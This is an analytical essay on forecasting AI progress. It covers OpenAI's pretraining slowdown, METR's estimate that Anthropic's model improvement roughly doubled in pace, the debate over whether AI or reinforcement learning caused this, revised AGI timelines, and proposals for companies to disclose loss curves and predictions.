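In late 2024, employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told reporters that their next models were falling short of expectations. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected their accounts. An OpenAI model called Orion was already as good as GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training, but by the end it had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini was improving more slowly than the company had expected, despite more data and computing power. Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, which was not as good as expected for its size and cost.

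One suspected cause was a shortage of good new text. OpenAI had tried training Orion on synthetic text, but employees said this made the model too much like its predecessors.

People drew different conclusions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another laboratory, said that the age of scaling was over. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "There is no wall", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw no evidence of levelling off. The article's headline said that scaling laws were breaking down, but the article concluded that overall progress was not slowing.

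OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the losses published in 2026 support the employees' description of it. Its loss of 0.876 was about 0.03 below GPT-4's, less than half the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That was still about as much improvement as the scaling laws implied, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI's staff may have hoped for more than their own curve predicted. The loss that OpenAI forecast for Orion before training would show whether they did, but the company has not published it.

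Pretraining still had room to improve. OpenAI's loss fell to about 0.76 in 2026, and Raschka took the new figures as support for the view that pretraining is not plateauing. The earlier slowdown also seems to have been more specific to OpenAI than the reports suggested. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted in an update to its analysis of the OpenAI curve that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. Anthropic's three Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025 had nearly equal losses, but its loss later resumed falling. The difference between the two companies fits gw's account of a backlog at OpenAI.

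Outsiders still lacked this information almost a year later. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several serious training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, including GPT-5's, had not brought any very large jumps. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built GPT-5 on GPT-4o's base model, GPT-5 provided evidence about more RL on an old base model but little about larger pretraining runs. Greenblatt's measurements of the pace of progress did not depend on which base model GPT-5 used. The length of tasks that models could complete on METR's tests had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run.

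An outsider who had seen OpenAI's loss chart in late 2024 could have correctly predicted that the loss would barely move for another year, but might also have wrongly predicted that capabilities would stall. OpenAI's ECI score instead rose by 21 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5, largely because of RL and longer answers. Private loss data would have improved a forecast of scores only if combined with OpenAI's RL results. The leak reached the public about three months before GPT-4.5 did, so newspaper readers got much of whatever lead the employees had.

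### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR's investigation at Anthropic allows a more direct comparison, because METR saw a lot of private data and published what it was allowed to. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

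They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) and Bot Mutiny give these figures:

| Basis of the estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise) |
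| Anthropic's models on its internal index, AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers on AECI | 1.4 |

The overall judgement is based on more than these scores, but outsiders can't see what else it is based on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version would not have settled every question.

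The scores of unreleased models changed the estimate only modestly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Anthropic had already put the figure at about 1.7 in a document accompanying one of its Haiku models, and that newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. The internal scores matter more for judging whether the rate of progress has changed. Mowshowitz says one could argue from public models alone that Mythos was a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after it, but the internal models make that hard to maintain.

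The LessWrong commenter dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways to see how much its interpretation depends on the trend lines. A jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if the slope also rises to 1.63 times its earlier value. If the slope changes ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to use it, the ratio is 1.69. dprkay also found that two of the unnamed internal models have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the recent trend of 29 points a year, that gap equals three weeks of progress, much less than Buck's two and a half months.

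Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows that a company can withhold useful information without redacting any numbers. The public version acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. Someone who read only that version might have guessed 1.3 or 1.5. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold for this kind of risk by mid-July.

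### The dispute over the cause

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, each model could speed up the development of a better one, and progress could keep accelerating. If the acceleration has another cause, it may have been a one-time increase in the rate of progress.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, makes the strongest public case for a single step. A comment there on METR's findings notes that the best public ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Separating the scores by company shows that this speed-up came from OpenAI, whose models then led the field for a while. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, so once both had, it was again the faster of the two and took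 the lead.

On this reading, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice, and large-scale RL on reasoning could explain both cases. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the agents of the time were too weak, and nostalgebraist sees no good reason to credit them with a similar acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic's acceleration was also visible in ordinary ECI scores, so finding it did not require the company's own index or internal models. nostalgebraist admits that the data for a single company are sparse and noisy.

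The timing is a problem for this account. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, but the company's trend did not break until several months later. If the account is right, Anthropic must have started with modest amounts of RL and scaled up much later in the year. That is possible, but outsiders cannot check it.

METR based its own reading on its confidence that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute, and on internal records of how staff used AI and what they thought it contributed. It gave little weight to informal staff polls, in which some estimates of the speed-up were as high as twelvefold. But EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, and that AI could not yet do the most important parts of model training by itself.

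Steady growth in total compute does not rule out the RL explanation, because a company can move compute from pretraining to RL. METR could have checked for such a shift, since Anthropic gave it pretraining metrics, RL metrics and the compute used for each, according to a passage of METR's report that Mowshowitz quotes. The public version of the report doesn't contain these data. It does contain a remark, quoted by dprkay, in which an Anthropic researcher favoured a factor other than AI as the explanation, but Anthropic redacted the name of that factor.

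METR's and nostalgebraist's views are fairly close. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, the period nostalgebraist is trying to explain. The 80% refers to the pace in October 2026. METR also said the figure for all developers may be lower, at 1.4, because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the twofold speed-up is an artefact.

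More RL plausibly accounted for much of the acceleration at first, with help from AI growing since. This fits dprkay's guess that the acceleration was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that RL made some of the recent progress easier to achieve, but points out that this is no reason to ignore the faster pace. Anyone who doubts that AI added much research labour has to conclude that each unit of research now produces more progress than expected. Either conclusion is a reason to forecast faster progress.

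A forecast for a year ahead still depends heavily on which cause is assumed. If Anthropic's pace stays at 29 points a year, its best AECI score will rise by 29 points. If help from AI doubles the pace again, with a steady climb from 29 to 58 over the year, the score will rise by about 44. The 15-point difference is roughly a year of progress at the pace before October 2025. Knowing the next model's score ten weeks early would be worth about 6 points, so for this forecast the redacted evidence on causes could be more valuable than the early score.

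### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, shows how much weight forecasters can put on evidence they have not seen. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. One event they forecast is the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

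Five days after METR published its report, the group made its forecasts much earlier, and the report was the largest single influence on the change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that this AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

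They calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. When they kept only the model's simulations that matched this speed-up, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027.

The 1.7 combines two uncertain judgements by METR, that the acceleration is twofold and that AI accounts for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale. Together they give a speed-up due to AI of 2^0.8, or 1.74. METR would not be surprised by an acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which would put the speed-up due to AI between 1.3^0.8, or 1.2, and 3^0.8, or 2.4. Someone persuaded by nostalgebraist might put AI's share of a twofold acceleration at 40%, which would make the speed-up 1.3. That would have been much less surprising under the model, and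 February 2027 would no longer be the right date to read from it.

The group's simpler methods depend less on METR's estimate. Extending the recent trend in AI models' research taste (their judgement about which experiments are worth running) gave a date of July or September 2027. A chart released by Anthropic, showing how much of its research AI could carry out, pointed to late 2027, and researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them pointed to mid-2028. An outsider could therefore have reached a date in 2027 or 2028 without METR's estimate, but the case for early 2027 depends heavily on it.

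Other forecasters revised their views by different amounts because they had started with different expectations. Mowshowitz made only minor changes because he had already concluded from the companies' public warnings that progress was speeding up. He notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's Ajeya Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, but in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already met its own definition of dramatic acceleration. That definition is progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, with AI as a plausible cause.

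### Four disclosures and what stands in their way

Anthropic's redactions are a good guide to which private data would help outsiders. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These records exist, and METR found them informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it redacted this material to avoid helping rival developers move faster. The same concern is an obstacle to nearly every disclosure a forecaster would want.

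If companies published the compute behind each loss for enough runs, outsiders could estimate the exponent, floor and compute multiplier, which they can't determine from the dated charts. The data would also help with the dispute over Anthropic. A METR staff member quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase thinks better compute efficiency, more than extra compute, is a very large component of the recent acceleration.

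The obstacle is that competitors most want to measure efficiency. Pachocki was willing to reveal where OpenAI stood on loss but not how much compute it had used to get there. A company could reveal less by stating each run's compute as a fraction of its largest run. The exponent and floor don't depend on the unit of compute, so an outsider who expected the next run to be five times larger could still predict its loss. Rivals would learn how quickly the company's methods were improving, but not what the methods were.

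Companies already record predictions before a run. The data that Anthropic showed METR included forecasts of a future model's results. Even ten predictions with stated ranges would be a useful check on a company's forecasts. If its 80% ranges contained the outcome only half the time, there would be about a 5% chance that eight or more of the ten outcomes fell inside them.

If a company publishes a prediction in advance, competitors and investors learn what is coming, and a miss is embarrassing. The company could avoid alerting them by publishing only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that doesn't reveal its contents but can be used later to check that nobody has changed it. The company could still keep quiet about its misses. To prevent that, it would have to promise to reveal every prediction by a fixed date, or give them all to an outside evaluator.

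RL curves with numbers on both axes would improve capability forecasts the most, because so much recent improvement came from training that pretraining loss does not capture. Forecasters could also use them to test nostalgebraist's explanation directly. If Anthropic greatly increased its RL compute in late 2025, the curve would show how large a jump in scores to expect from that alone.

The chart also has to show the compute used for answering. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested in a note of December 5, 2026 that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A company can improve this skill while its base model's loss hardly changes, which may be why the trend in OpenAI's loss bent in 2026 while the trends in ECI and METR's own capability index did not. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full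 reports. A company could test it by plotting scores against RL compute at several fixed answer lengths.

Besides being commercially sensitive, an RL curve holds for only one base model and one set of training problems, and those problems are also private and expensive. Scores on public benchmarks would be easier to share, but they stop being informative once models approach full marks, and METR found that even Anthropic's internal benchmarks were increasingly close to that point.

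**A third party could score every company's models on a shared held-out dataset.** Each company now measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare OpenAI's base models with Anthropic's. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a dataset for testing every frontier developer (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Kaplan has said he is eager to collaborate on shared measures. The scorer would need the models' probabilities for each token, which companies do not normally give to outsiders, and would have to replace the text whenever it might have leaked into training data. Running some older models on each new text would keep the results comparable over time.

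Companies could still manipulate the result. Larsen and colleagues give as examples an unusual tokenizer, a training objective other than predicting the next token, and training data chosen to worsen the loss in ways that are hard to undo. Auditors could read the training code and data, and could briefly retrain a model to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden. But they may not be able to tell whether a change is a trick or a real improvement in method.

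Companies would have little reason to distort a score used only for forecasting, but they would have more if it were used to limit training, as OpenAI proposed for perplexity. Such limits would also make the score less useful to forecasters. Larsen and colleagues expect companies under a cap to keep discovering better methods without using them in large runs, so the published loss would stay flat while unused progress built up. According to gw's account of OpenAI's two lost years, a similar buildup led to the sudden fall in loss that ended the last flat stretch.
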